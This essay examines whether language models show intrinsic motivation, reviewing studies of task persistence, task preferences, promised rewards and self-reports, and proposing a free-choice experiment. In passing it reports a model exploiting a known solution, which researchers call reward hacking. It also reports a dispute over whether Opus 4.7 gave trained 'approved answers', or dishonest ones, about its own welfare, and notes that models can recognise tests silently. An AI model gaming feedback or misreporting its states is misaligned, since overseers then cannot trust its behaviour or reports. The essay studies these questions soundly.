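| Why the model persists | The activity is already complete | Nobody will read the output | The persona changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion habit | Stops, or offers further help | Little change | Little change |
| Guess at what the experimenter wants | Depends on hints in the prompt | Persists less | Depends on whether the new persona aims to please |
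| Persona with stock interests | Starts another puzzle | Little change | Persists less if the new persona dislikes puzzles |
| Interest in the activity | Starts another puzzle if it offers something new | Little change | Hard to predict |

Completion is the easiest of the three to vary. The experimenter can release the model either after the last puzzle in a set or halfway through the set. A model with only a completion habit should stop if the set is finished and continue if it isn't.

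Telling the model that nobody will read its output is less reliable, because the model may treat the statement as false or as a sign that it is being tested on how it behaves when unobserved.

Changing the model's persona is informative mainly if the model persists anyway. Suppose the system prompt describes a bored clerk who dislikes puzzles. If the model keeps writing puzzles, its usual character is probably not the reason. But if it stops, it may only be following the instruction to act bored, as an actor who loves puzzles would on stage.

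A completion habit could also keep a model working with no sign of enjoyment. When Anthropic asked Claude Mythos Preview to prove an algebraic inequality that has no proof, the model soon noticed that the problem was underspecified. It wrote several times that it was stuck and claimed to give up, but it kept trying. Meanwhile, internal activity that Anthropic associates with the concept of desperation rose and stayed high. This resembles ego-involved persistence in people. However, the model was not free to stop in Deci's sense, because the request still stood.

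### When people and models choose their own goals

Nobody seems to have tried these changes on a model released from a task. The closest evidence on whether models respond to progress and completion comes from a game in which players choose their own goals. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared 175 people with five models that each played 50 times.

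The players brewed six potions, each with a fixed recipe of two or four ingredients in a particular order. After some practice, they had 144 trials in which they picked a potion, chose the ingredients and learned whether the recipe was right. They then took a surprise test on all the potions. People earned no extra money or course credit for learning the recipes, so the researchers consider their efforts to learn largely intrinsically motivated. The models played a text version, with a record of their earlier trials in the prompt.

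| Player | Chose the same potion as on the previous trial | Recipe correct, free choice | Recipe correct, surprise test |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 54% | 40% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53% | 70% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 93% | 87% | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93% | 7% | 16% |
| Qwen3 32B | 94% | 68% | 19% |
| Centaur | 35% | 26% | 17% |

(Centaur is a model that its developers trained further on data from psychology experiments.)

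People tended to learn the recipes gradually and then rehearse them in turn. Three of the models settled on very few goals. Measured by entropy, people's choices were as varied as if they had used about 5.3 of the six potions equally often. For GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5, the figure was about 1.1.

These two models repeated themselves equally often, but in opposite circumstances. GPT-5 typically found the recipe for an easy potion and kept brewing it, even with nothing left to learn. Molinaro and colleagues describe this as a sign of "reward hacking", exploiting a known solution to collect positive feedback. A completion habit doesn't explain it well, because a model with that habit should have moved on after solving the recipe. A habit of producing correct answers explains it better. The prompt might too, because it described a game about creating potions, and repeating a known recipe creates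 one every time.

Sonnet 4.5 usually repeated a potion that it had failed to make, and in all 50 runs it chose the first potion on the list most often. Neither pattern depended much on whether the model was making progress. Unlike many people, it hardly ever worked through the possible recipes in order, so the repetition may not reflect determination to finish.

The game's theme made little difference either. When the researchers replaced the potions with acrobatic moves or invented words, GPT-5 repeated its previous goal 99 per cent of the time. They also told some models to act as university students earning course credit. GPT-5 and Qwen repeated their goals about as often as before, while Gemini's rate fell from 53 to 33 per cent. This is only a weak test of the persona explanation, because a student has no obvious reason to prefer one potion to another.

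The models may have repeated some choices because they could see their earlier ones in the conversation. Molinaro and colleagues cut the visible history to as few as 12 trials, and the models' choice of goals hardly changed. However, 12 trials with the same potion still give a model a clear pattern to copy.

Gemini, by contrast, learned nearly every recipe, and when prompted to reason step by step, it repeated its previous goal only 30 per cent of the time and more often cycled through the potions. The researchers suggest that it solved the recipes sooner and used the remaining trials to practise. If so, its choices responded to progress, though a model imitating a good student might make the same choices.

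In a second game, models filled fishing nets with crabs, octopuses or fish. Switching animals emptied the current net, but the offers varied so much that switching was often worthwhile. People persisted with an animal for longer than was best. GPT-5 persisted even longer and filled fewer nets, averaging 36.7 compared with 38.6 for people. Sonnet 4.5 switched animals in only 10 of 40 runs, and only once in each of those. It responded so little to the offers that its persistence is hard to interpret as interest in filling nets.

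Neither game had a stop option or a release message, so neither measured free-choice persistence. The models tested are also no longer the strongest available, but in an exploratory run, the newer GPT-5.4 played the potion game through a web page, as people had, and still repeated its previous goal 84 per cent of the time, whether or not the recipe worked.

### Which tasks do Claude models prefer?

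Models can be much more selective when they choose between tasks they have not started. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote 3,600 tasks, most of them based on real use, and offered them in pairs, as it had with Opus 4. It told the model in the prompt that the choice was entirely up to the model. Anthropic then converted the choices into ratings, much as chess players are rated from their results, and had another model score each task for properties such as helpfulness and difficulty.

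Helpfulness, harmlessness and difficulty were the best predictors of the model's choices. Anthropic trains its models to be helpful and harmless, so a trained default would produce roughly this pattern. But helpfulness doesn't fully explain the choices. When Anthropic asked the model to pick the most helpful task instead, the resulting ranking correlated at only 0.48 with its ranking of preferred tasks. Other rewordings, such as asking which task seemed most enjoyable or engaging, changed the ranking much less, with correlations between 0.73 and 0.89.

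One of those rewordings said that other agents would complete any tasks the model didn't choose. Both tasks would then get done, so the model had less reason to choose the more useful one, yet its ranking of the tasks stayed similar. This is good evidence against the idea that the model just picks whichever task helps most.

The persona explanation is still possible, however. Mythos Preview favoured philosophical and creative work, including inventing languages, and Anthropic may have trained a character with those tastes. In follow-up experiments, the model liked inventing music, mathematics or ecosystems just as much as inventing languages, but it liked the language task much less when it involved only a simple vocabulary list. Its choices seem to have depended more on novelty and complexity than on subject. Reeve and Deci looked for a similar preference in people when they counted time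 spent on new puzzles as a sign of interest.

Correlations can't show which property of a task affects a choice, because difficult tasks also tend to be novel and complex. For Claude Opus 4.8, released the following month, Anthropic rewrote each of 50 tasks to change only one property. It then recorded how often the models chose each version over a fixed set of other tasks. The models strongly avoided harm, which Anthropic says its training directly aims for. Their preference rose with difficulty up to a point and then fell, and Opus 4.8's peaked earliest and fell fastest.

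Interest could explain this curve, since people often find easy puzzles boring and impossible ones frustrating. Training could also explain it. A model trained to be useful might skip trivial tasks because they offer little chance to help, and avoid very hard ones because failed attempts score badly.

Opus 4.8 also had the weakest preference of the models tested for inventing things and for deciding the form of its own output. This would complicate a free-choice test, because such a model, once released from the task, might go back to its puzzles because they are well defined and free time is not. An equally well-defined baseline activity would show whether the puzzles themselves made any difference.

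Models differ in the tasks they prefer. Opus 4.8's favourite tasks were almost entirely technical, while *claude fable 5*, an online copy of Anthropic's June 2026 system card, reports that Mythos 5 preferred more creative and narrative tasks. Tone can matter too. Most of the models that Anthropic compared with Opus 4.8 preferred moderately warm requests to cold or gushing ones, but Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 did not avoid tasks worded coldly or contemptuously. An experimenter should therefore introduce the target and baseline activities in the same tone, because a preference for friendly users could otherwise be mistaken for an interest in the target activity.

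Picking a task from a pair is also different from returning to it unasked. Anthropic says it did not test whether Opus 4.8 acts on its preferences consistently across situations, which is part of what a free-choice period would test.

### When training shapes the reports too

Ryan, Koestner and Deci proposed checking people's persistence against their reported interest. This check is less useful for models because the same training can affect both. Suppose a model learned from many examples in which an assistant debugs programs and says how satisfying it is. The model might then persist at debugging and rate it as very interesting. If it saw fewer such examples for form-filling, both measures would be lower for that task, and persistence would correlate with reported interest even if the model had no interest in either activity.

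People also learn what to say about their motives, but a developer can change both a model's behavior and how it describes itself in a single training run. Anthropic found signs of this in Mythos Preview, which often hedged about whether it had experiences. Anthropic traced the hedging with influence functions, a method for estimating which training examples contributed to an output, and often found material about the model's character, specifically about uncertainty over its consciousness. The hedging also drew on other kinds of examples and varied in wording, so the model was not merely repeating memorized text.

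A public dispute over Claude Opus 4.7 shows how hard such reports are to interpret. *Opus 4.7 Part 3*, by thezvi, reports that the model rated its own circumstances at 4.5 out of 7, higher than any earlier model, including Mythos Preview at 4. The rating rose even though an internal measure of positive emotion was about the same as Mythos Preview's. Anthropic attributed part of the increase to the model giving less weight to its own welfare, but could not tell whether this reflected less concern, a tendency to deny its own welfare when asked, or something else. In 99 per cent of interviews, Opus 4.7 also warned that its reports might not mean much because they came from training.

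thezvi concludes that Opus 4.7 had learned to give "approved answers". He thinks it was mostly lying, but allows that it may have had the reported experiences only while Anthropic was assessing it. Commentators he quotes noticed that the model described troubling facts about its situation in phrases close to instructions that Anthropic had once put in Claude's system prompt, such as treating them as "interesting rather than troubling". One of them gave the model the opening line of a text about retiring old models and let it continue. All eight continuations took a similar attitude, and the eight from Opus 4.6 were completely different.

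Chris Olah of Anthropic replied that he knew of no training he would expect to make these reports less honest, though he could be wrong, and that the company would investigate. The commentator Janus suggested that this could happen without direct training. Text about how Anthropic wants Claude to feel has been public for some time and may have entered the training data. The model may also have learned more generally to produce whatever Anthropic would like to see.

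The borrowed phrases are fairly good evidence that Anthropic's writing influenced the reports. They are weaker evidence that the reports are false, since a grieving person may describe real grief in a counsellor's words. Many of the examples also came from social media, where people tend to post the most striking conversations. In June, thezvi still held in *Opus 4.8 Part 2* that Opus 4.7 was right to say its reports in such assessments could not be trusted. But the model's warning can't establish this by itself, because it is also a self-report.

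A model's reports about itself also change with what it has just read, as Grok 4's ratings of its own experience did. Claude Opus 5 put the probability that its interests matter morally at 41 per cent, but thezvi notes that its estimate fell to between 15 and 35 per cent when it had access to the draft system card and internal documents.

Another option is to compare a model's self-reports with its internal activity, as Mythos 5 repeatedly asked Anthropic to do, according to *claude fable 5*. Anthropic measured how strongly internal activity in Mythos Preview and three other models matched various emotion concepts just before each model began a task. Task preference correlated with more intense emotion concepts (0.35 to 0.43), but not reliably with more pleasant ones (−0.14 to 0.22). If anything, this looks more like engagement than enjoyment.

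The text of the task might explain even this, because a request from a frightened pet owner may activate the concept of fear regardless of how the model regards the work. Internal measurements can show when a model's reports change without an apparent internal cause, as Opus 4.7's rating seems to have done, but they can't yet confirm that a model is interested in what it is doing.

### Can a trained disposition be intrinsic?

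Some sceptics may think that a trained model can never be intrinsically motivated, so further measurement is unnecessary. They would argue that the model persists because training rewarded that kind of behaviour, and that any behaviour that exists because of a reward is extrinsic.

If this argument worked, it would also rule out intrinsic motivation in people. Human curiosity presumably evolved because it helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. A chess player may have taken up the game because her father praised her for it. Neither fact means she now plays to survive or to earn praise. Deci's definition covers learned motives as well as innate ones. Motivation is extrinsic when the person is acting now for a separate reward, and a model in a free-choice period normally receives no training reward for writing another puzzle.

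But it doesn't follow that the model is intrinsically motivated. Evolution and learning left the chess player with a present motive, such as enjoyment of a difficult position. Training might have left the model with only a tendency to follow one puzzle with another. Someone who reaches for the light switch during a power cut does so out of habit, not for a reward or because they enjoy pressing switches. The model's persistence could be a similar habit, with neither extrinsic nor intrinsic motivation.

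A more useful test is whether persistence changes with the activity. Someone interested in puzzles usually gets bored when they become too easy, keeps going while making progress, and looks for a new one after solving the last. A habit need not change in any of these ways. By this standard, GPT-5's and Sonnet 4.5's behaviour in the potion game looks much more like habit than interest, while Gemini's looks more like interest. Mythos Preview's preference for complex and novel tasks also looks more like interest, although it was a preference about which tasks to choose, not how long to stay with them.

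The test can produce both false negatives and false positives. People can enjoy knitting plain rows for hours, so an activity can be interesting without offering much progress or novelty. A habit can also respond to some features of an activity. A completion habit responds to completion, and a model trained on success may learn to avoid tasks that are too hard for it. A response to one such feature is therefore weak evidence of intrinsic motivation.

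Responses that training is unlikely to have rewarded are stronger evidence of intrinsic motivation. Suppose a released model used up the variations on an easy type of puzzle and then moved to a harder one, where it made more mistakes. A habit of producing correct answers would not explain the switch, because another easy puzzle would have scored at least as well. Training may also have rewarded variety and challenge. But even then, if the model sought both across activities that were absent from its training, its behaviour would be hard to distinguish from what psychologists call interest when they study people.

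## Does withdrawing a reward change what a model does next?

People tend to spend less of their free time on an activity after earning a reward for it and then losing the reward, which is called the undermining effect. A trained habit has no obvious reason to weaken in this way, so the same effect in a model might look like evidence of a motive that rewards can damage. Testing for it requires giving the model a reward and then withdrawing it, but training rewards have ended before the experiment begins, and any reward promised during the experiment is only text.

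### Training reward has already stopped

A released model with fixed weights receives no training reward for anything it does, whether or not a user asked for it. The model might therefore seem to pass a version of Deci's test whenever it persists at something, since the behaviour continues after the reward has ended.

Persistence without training reward is no evidence of intrinsic motivation in a deployed model, because the behaviour would continue whatever its cause. If a rat has learned to press a lever for food and the food stops coming, the rat gradually presses less. Psychologists call this extinction, and it happens because the rat is still learning. A deployed model with fixed weights has the same weights after a million unrewarded replies as after the first, so its behaviour doesn't extinguish, and a habit can last as long as an interest.

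Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial Effort* that models, unlike people, don't become more accurate with practice or less accurate with fatigue when an experimenter gives them the same kind of problem many times in separate calls.

A developer could restart training and stop rewarding puzzles there, but even this would not reproduce extinction. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the change to the weights after a reply y is proportional to

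(r − b) ∇ log π(y),

where r is the reply's score, b is the score the algorithm expected, π(y) is the probability the model gave to the reply, and ∇ log π(y) is the direction in which to move the weights to make the reply more probable. If every reply scores zero, the expected score soon falls to zero as well. Then r − b is zero and the weights stay where they are. Puzzle-writing would fade only if something else scored higher, and in that case the developer would be training the model to do the other thing, which is more than withdrawing a reward.

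A model also cannot directly observe whether anyone is scoring its replies. Deci's students knew he had stopped paying the dollar because he told them. A model trained on thousands of scored programming problems may see much the same kind of text after its release as it did in training, with no sign that the scoring has stopped.

*The Missing Drive*, a 2026 workshop paper, raises the possibility that training has already suppressed a model's equivalent of intrinsic motivation before a test withdraws any reward. It starts from the psychologist Teresa Amabile's theory that creative work requires intrinsic motivation, which outside pressure suppresses. The paper leaves aside whether models experience motivation and looks for mechanisms that play the same role. It argues that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which scores replies according to people's judgements, acts on a model as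 outside pressure acts on a person.

The evidence for this claim is thin so far. The paper includes freedom from outside pressure among five dimensions of motivation and offers experiments on three of them, but the abstract doesn't identify this as one of the three. Another problem with the comparison is that the undermining effect in people reduces the behaviour that earned the reward, whereas training reward increases it. If human feedback made a model's stories less varied, the formula above could explain this without any loss of interest, because training would have made high-scoring stories more probable and the rest less probable.

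*On the Creativity of AI Agents* (2026) says that current agents built on language models lack intrinsic motivation. Engineers can reward an agent for exploring, but the paper calls this a synthetic approximation of the interest in the task itself that theories of creativity describe. If that is right, training on human feedback could not have suppressed the models' interest in a task, because they had none.

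### Do promised rewards affect models at all?

An experimenter can withdraw a promised reward at will. Before testing what happens when the promise ends, it makes sense to check whether the promise changes the model's behavior while it is in effect.

In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) put ten prefixes in front of 1,305 tasks and gave them to five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. One prefix read "Successfully completing this task will earn you a $1000 reward". Others threatened punishment, appealed to guilt or a higher purpose, or called the task meaningless.

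The promise of $1000 raised the models' ratings of their own motivation and had a large effect on their choices. When the researchers offered two tasks and attached the promise to one at random, the models chose the paid task 81.1 per cent of the time on average, compared with the 50 per cent expected if the promise had no effect. The figure ranged from 67.9 per cent for Gemini to 95.1 per cent for Mistral 7B, a small open model.

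The promise had much less effect on the work itself. Encouraging prefixes led some models to put in more effort or do slightly better, but the gains were uneven. For four of the five models, threatening a loss of money worked better than promising a gain. Discouraging prefixes reliably made the work worse.

Cues in the prompts may explain some of this. In one discouraging prefix, the researchers told the models that there was "no point in trying hard", so a short, careless answer was arguably what the prompt requested. Similarly, offering $1000 for one of two tasks makes it fairly clear which one the model is supposed to pick. The researchers also stopped each model as soon as it had named its choice, so choosing the paid task didn't commit it to any work.

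Nahum and colleagues did not follow the task with a free-choice period. The closest they came was to ask models, after a task, how motivated they would be to do a similar one. In a person, a lower answer after paid work than after unpaid work would suggest that payment had undermined intrinsic motivation. But the researchers asked this only when the task had no prefix. A simple first experiment would be to ask it after tasks with the $1000 prefix too, adding a note that no more money is available, although this would measure only what models report.

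Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Choice Behavior of Large Language Models*, took their design more directly from Deci. They drew on self-determination theory, the broader theory of motivation that he developed with Ryan, and replaced time spent on an activity with how often a model chose it. Four GPT and Llama models browsed an imitation question-and-answer site, where they could open one question after another until they decided to leave. The experiment had three conditions:

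| Condition | What the site showed |
|---|---|
| Independent | Questions without any sign of their popularity |
| Social influence | Counts of views, likes and answers, all starting at zero |
| Induced social influence | The same counts, but nine unpopular questions started with 50 views |

Without the counts, the models favoured questions about technology and science and mostly neglected history and the arts. Wu and colleagues treat this preference as the intrinsic part of the models' behaviour. Visible counts made the models concentrate on fewer questions, largely the ones they already favoured. The 50 extra views drew them to questions they had ignored, but most of the questions they had favoured before stayed popular.

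This shows that outside information can shift a model's choices without erasing its earlier preferences. It doesn't test the effect of a reward, because a model gained nothing by opening a popular question. The researchers also didn't remove the counts after showing them. If they had, no effect could have lasted, because they cleared the model's context after each visit, and the next visit without counts would have been the same as one in the independent condition. An experiment on undermining therefore has to keep the history of the reward in the context.

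### Money and accuracy

Belotti and colleagues tested whether promising money changed the accuracy of 23 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They used eight tasks that economists give people to measure effort, such as adding numbers, solving small Sudokus and counting the zeros in a table. Each model attempted each task 20 times under each set of instructions. Average accuracy was 68.6 per cent when the models were promised $0.50 for every correct answer and 68.1 per cent when they were told there was no payment. Telling the models to act as human participants made no difference either. For individual models and tasks, accuracy was sometimes higher and sometimes lower with the promise of money, and the differences looked like chance variation.

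The models had room to improve, since they solved only about a quarter of the Sudokus. A model can write more or fewer tokens before it answers, even if the computation for each token is fixed, and Nahum and colleagues found that the threat of losing money led models to write more. Belotti and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that a model has no "effort margin" because each query triggers a fixed computational process regardless of the pay described in the prompt. They also capped replies at 2,048 tokens, including any reasoning, and marked longer ones as wrong, so a model that worked harder on a Sudoku could have lost marks for it.

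Accuracy may also be a poor measure of whether money has an effect. Zhou and Ackerman report in their post *Do LLMs Have Desires?* that even their most forceful instruction to try hard did not raise scores on standard tests of science, mathematics and programming. Models apparently already do their best on such problems, so Zhou and Ackerman studied writing instead in the accompanying paper, *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026). Given their result, it is not surprising that $0.50 did not raise accuracy either.

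### Do models work harder for outcomes they prefer?

Zhou and Ackerman first had seven models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving a certain number of giant pandas or of another animal, and ranked the outcomes by each model's preferences. The rankings were consistent and predicted about 94 per cent of the choices the researchers had set aside for checking.

They then entered the models in imaginary writing competitions. The prompt said that if the model's essay won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which came from either the top third or the bottom third of that model's own ranking. A panel of three language models compared the two essays without knowing which outcome went with which. The researchers did the same with grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents, and translations from Chinese. They also varied other parts of the prompt, to check that the models could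 write better or worse and that the judges could tell:

| Version of the prompt | Compared with | How often its text won |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranks high | Outcome it ranks low | 51.2% |
| Urges the model to make its best effort | No urging | 76.8% |
| Calls the model "world-class" | Calls it "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% |

The result for preferred outcomes is indistinguishable from the 50 per cent expected by chance. A larger gap between the two outcomes in the model's ranking didn't change this, and neither did letting the models reason before writing essays. The models wrote no better with the prospect of saving 1,000 human lives than in a competition with nothing at stake.

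Zhou and Ackerman conclude that these rankings should not count as evidence of desires that motivate behaviour. However, their experiment tests a kind of extrinsic motivation, because saving pandas is separate from writing the essay. Someone absorbed in an essay about bike lanes might write equally well whatever the sponsor was funding. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether a model could be interested in writing for its own sake. It does mean that an experimenter studying undermining can't assume an outcome is a reward just because the model chooses it over another. The money for the pandas might not have affected the model's work, so withdrawing it might not remove a reward.

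Money for the model itself may be an especially doubtful reward. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used preferences that models had expressed outside a set of games to predict how the games' final rounds would turn out for the model's own payoff, its partner's payoff, inequality and the environment. The predictions differed from the models' actual choices most consistently on the model's own payoff.

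### Objections to the competition experiment

In the comments on *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, one reader objected that the models could probably tell the competition was fake. The reply was that harmful outcomes in the same prompts did change the writing, and that the models' written reasoning showed belief in the scenario much more often than suspicion.

This only partly answers the objection. Post-training teaches models to avoid helping with harm, so a model might write a worse essay for a sponsor of bioweapons without believing that the sponsor exists. Its written reasoning also may not show whether it believes the sponsor is real, since models can recognise a test without mentioning it.

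Another reader suggested a more natural request, in which a student needs help with a course that leads to a career saving pandas. The reply was that realism has to be balanced against the risk of hinting at what the researchers want, because models notice and act on such hints. A free-choice test would have the same problem, because a convincing story about a reward may reveal what the experimenter expects to happen after the reward ends.

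A third reader asked how people behave in the same situation. The study had no human comparison. The reply cited scope and budget as the reasons and agreed that a comparison would be useful. This gap is serious because a person may much prefer saving elephants to saving cockroaches and still write equally well for both, either because they want to win regardless or because they can't write any better. The result shows that preferred outcomes didn't improve the models' writing, but without data from people, it doesn't show that models differ from people in this respect.

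A fourth reader cited the study by Nahum and colleagues, in which models tended to choose the tasks they had rated as more motivating. The reply was that Zhou and Ackerman kept the task the same and changed only the outcome, whereas a model rating its motivation for a task may be predicting how well it will do. The data from Nahum and colleagues are compatible with this, since the models' motivation ratings correlated at 0.78 across tasks with their ratings of their own mastery. Motivation correlated more strongly with rated interest, at 0.93, but interest and mastery are hard to separate because tasks rated high on one were often rated high on the other.

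The studies also measured different outcomes. Promised money strongly affected which task a model chose, affected the quality of its work unevenly, and had no detectable effect on accuracy. A free-choice period measures choices, so a promise is more likely to affect persistence there than the null results for accuracy suggest. But a model can also respond to cues about what is expected of it most easily through its choices.

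### Four predictions for a withdrawal experiment

Suppose an experimenter runs many sessions in which a model writes ten word puzzles. In half of the sessions, the experimenter uses prompts to promise a payment for each puzzle and to report each payment as the model earns it. The experimenter then announces that the money has run out, releases the model from the task and measures its free-choice persistence. The other sessions are the same but never mention money. As in Deci's single-session experiments, D is the rewarded group's average persistence minus the unrewarded group's.

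The experimenter also needs to know whether the promised reward influenced the model's choices while it was on offer. One way to test this is to let the model choose a few times between another puzzle and a form to fill in, with a reward only for the puzzle. The experimenter can then add puzzles until every session has ten before the release. Without this step, the rewarded sessions might contain more puzzles, and the model might persist longer simply because it had more of them to copy.

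Four hypotheses make these predictions:

| Hypothesis | Choices while the reward is on offer | D after the reward ends |
|---|---|---|
| The promise has no effect | No change | About zero |
| Behaviour returns to baseline | More puzzles | About zero |
| The reward undermines a real motive | More puzzles | Negative |
| The model reproduces undermining from texts | More puzzles | Negative |

If the promise never affects the model's choices, a D of zero isn't evidence against intrinsic motivation, because the promise may not have worked as a reward. If the promise does affect choices and D is still zero, the model probably responds to the offer only while it lasts. That would be some evidence against a motive that rewards damage as they do in people. But a D of zero could also mean, as it could in people, that there was no interest to lose, so the experimenter should first compare the puzzles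 with the baseline activity.

The model may stop because it takes "The money has run out" to mean that the job is over, which could make D negative without either kind of undermining. The unrewarded sessions therefore need a similar announcement about something unimportant, for example that the program will no longer number the puzzles.

Payment could also increase D. It suggests somebody values the puzzles, so a model trained to guess what users want may write more of them even after payment stops. This could hide an undermining effect of about the same size.

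### Why a motive and a textbook predict the same result

The undermining effect appears in textbooks and in popular writing about schools and management, so a large language model's training data almost certainly includes many descriptions of people losing interest in an activity after being paid for it. The idea is also older than the experiments. In *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer*, Mark Twain observes that wealthy gentlemen who drive coaches for pleasure would resign if they were offered wages, because that would turn it into work.

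A prompt that describes paid puzzles, an end to the payments and some free time closely resembles these texts, and in many of them the person then stops working on the puzzle. A model could therefore produce a negative D by repeating this familiar pattern, much as one of Bose's models conformed when the prompt named the Asch experiment.

The models' self-reports resemble common beliefs about human motivation. Nahum and colleagues asked people how motivated a typical human would be to do each of 60 tasks, and their answers correlated at 0.47 with the models' ratings of their own motivation. The models reported high motivation to volunteer at an animal shelter, which a language model can't do. If models have learned which tasks people enjoy, they may also have learned how payment affects that enjoyment.

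More detailed predictions don't distinguish a real motive from imitation. If the model has a real motive like a person's, an expected payment should reduce its interest in an activity more than a surprise one, praise should increase its interest, and payment should do little to reduce interest in an already dull activity. But researchers have published all these patterns, so a model that imitates the literature well would reproduce them too.

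Bayes' rule shows why a larger sample wouldn't help. It gives the odds of a real motive over imitation after a negative D as

odds after = odds before × P(D < 0 | motive) / P(D < 0 | imitation).

If both hypotheses make a negative D 70 per cent likely, the fraction is 1 and the odds stay the same. A large sample could show beyond reasonable doubt that D is negative, and so count against the two hypotheses that predict zero, without helping to decide between a motive and imitation. To do that, the experimenter needs a version of the test in which imitation is less likely to produce the effect. If a negative D had a probability of 60 per cent under a real motive and only 20 per cent under imitation, observing one would triple the odds in favour of a motive. (These probabilities are invented.)

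### An unfamiliar activity and an unnamed reward

One such version would use an activity that no text describes and a reward that is not identified as one. The model might arrange made-up symbols according to rules given only in the prompt. After each arrangement, the harness could show it a letter on a topic it had already chosen to read about in other sessions, as Claude Opus 4 did in Tagliabue and Dung's virtual rooms. The prompt would not mention payment, prizes or psychology. After several rounds, the experimenter would stop the letters, let the model do whatever it chose, and measure how often it returned to the symbols. In the comparison sessions, the model would see the same letters at moments unrelated to its progress, so that both groups read the same material.

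The letters would have to pass the same check as the money, which is that the model chooses the symbols more often while letters follow them. Many unnamed rewards may fail this check. The $1000 promise may have worked so well because it was explicit, but an explicit promise also makes the situation easy to recognise.

*Mimicry without understanding* (2026) offers a precedent for using invented materials. It tested whether models' decision biases copy human choices, using two fictional currencies, Tenits and Tanas. The prompt said that the currencies were worth the same but that people tended to treat them differently, and the researchers reversed which one people supposedly preferred in some sessions. In a second study, the examples of people's choices were uninformative. For instance, the prompt said that people preferred 28 Tanas to 26 Tenits, which isn't evidence that they favored Tanas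 as a currency, because 28 is more than 26.

An experimenter could use the same reversal with a model, opening some sessions with a report that people in an invented country lose interest in arranging symbols after their payments end, and others with a report that they become keener. If the model's persistence matched the report it had read, that would show it can act out a described effect. It would not show that the model does so when the prompt describes no effect, so the version with no report would still be necessary.

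Varying the clues in steps would be more informative. One set of sessions could name Deci's experiment, another could use money and word puzzles without naming it, a third an invented currency and the symbols, and a fourth the unnamed letters. If all four rewards affected the model's choices about equally while on offer, but D moved towards zero as the clues disappeared, imitation would be the better explanation. If D stayed equally negative throughout, a real motive would be more plausible.

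Both a D of zero and a negative D would leave some doubt about the model's motive. According to cognitive evaluation theory, a reward undermines intrinsic motivation when it feels controlling, and a letter that arrives without any stated condition may not feel that way. A real motive could therefore survive the unnamed reward and produce a D of zero. A negative D could reflect a general disposition learned from text. The model may have learned from many stories that people stop doing things once they are no longer rewarded for them, and may apply this pattern to symbols and letters that none of the stories mention. The experimenter would need evidence other than the drop to show that the model had been interested in the symbols.

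## How would a sound test be run, and how should its results be read?

Withdrawing a reward can weaken an interest only if that interest already exists. An experimenter should therefore first test whether a model persists longer at one activity than at a comparable one, and then look for the reason. The design below illustrates this with word puzzles. Nobody has run it, and other activities and numbers could work as well.

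### Choosing the activities

The target activity is inventing word puzzles, each with a clue, a solution and a sentence explaining the solution. The baseline activity is writing catalogue entries for imaginary household objects, each with a name, a description and a sentence on how to use the object. Each puzzle or entry takes about 120 words and fits into one turn. None depends on an earlier one, so the model can stop after any of them without leaving work unfinished.

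Form-filling would be a worse baseline than catalogue entries because it is tedious. Wang and colleagues let models choose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task. At the same output length, models usually chose the shorter version more often for tedious tasks, such as sorting words alphabetically, than for creative ones, such as writing crossword clues. If a model left forms sooner than puzzles, it might be avoiding the forms rather than be particularly attracted to the puzzles. Catalogue entries reduce this problem because they also require some invention.

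Neither activity should benefit anyone. If solving puzzles helped a children's hospital, a model might keep working for the children's sake. In an exploratory experiment, *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) found that models put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient.

The model also needs other activities it can switch to. Here they are commenting on old news articles and describing walks through an imaginary town, again at about 120 words a turn. In a pilot, the experimenter adjusts these alternatives until about half of the catalogue runs are still on catalogue entries after five free turns. If nearly every run stayed or nearly every run left, a difference between the two activities being compared would be hard to see.

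A model can't choose sensibly among activities it knows nothing about. Tagliabue and Dung therefore had their models visit all four rooms and see the first 25 words of every letter before free exploration began. In this design, the model sees one finished example of each activity before it starts work.

### Running one session

Each session goes through the same steps:

1. The harness assigns the session at random to puzzles or catalogue entries and shows the examples.
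2. It asks for ten items, one per turn, without announcing the total.
3. It sends a release message: "The instructions above no longer apply, and you have no remaining tasks. You may do any of the following, switch between them, or end the session at any time." Below this are four options in random order: the activity the model has been doing, the two alternatives, and a tool that ends the session.
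4. For up to 30 more turns, it returns only the model's own output and any article the model has asked for.

The release message lists the options only once, because repeating them every turn would keep suggesting the activity. The message is also deliberately flat in tone, unlike the system prompt Szeider gave his agents, which ended with "Enjoy!" and so hinted that a good agent would find something to enjoy.

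The experimenter records the model's first choice and the number of turns before it leaves its original activity. In the terms used in *What can we learn from free exploration lab experiments?*, the first choice reflects activity selection, and the number of turns reflects activity investment, which is how much effort and persistence someone puts into an activity. Using the stop tool or doing something that isn't on the list counts as leaving. The experimenter also notes where the model went, whether it came back, and any turn in which it wrote that it had finished.

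The order of the options matters most when a model has little preference among them. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), researchers showed models pairs of financial options in both orders. Position decided none of the choices when one option was plainly better, 14 per cent when the model had to weigh a higher return against a higher risk, and 42 per cent when the researchers had matched the options to be equally attractive to the model. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports that some models' choices also changed when the labels "a" and "b" became "x" and "y", so the release message doesn't letter or number the options.

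Randomising the order gives each option the same advantage from being at the top of the list, which a model may still favour. Four options have 24 possible orders. Using each order 17 times for puzzles and 17 times for catalogue entries gives 408 sessions of each.

The main result is the gap, which is the percentage of puzzle sessions still on puzzles after five free turns minus the percentage of catalogue sessions still on catalogue entries at that point. If 60 per cent of puzzle sessions and 50 per cent of catalogue sessions are still on their original task, the gap is 10 percentage points.

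### Controls for the rival explanations

If there is a gap in favour of puzzles, the experimenter repeats both halves of the experiment, changing one thing at a time, and checks whether the gap remains.

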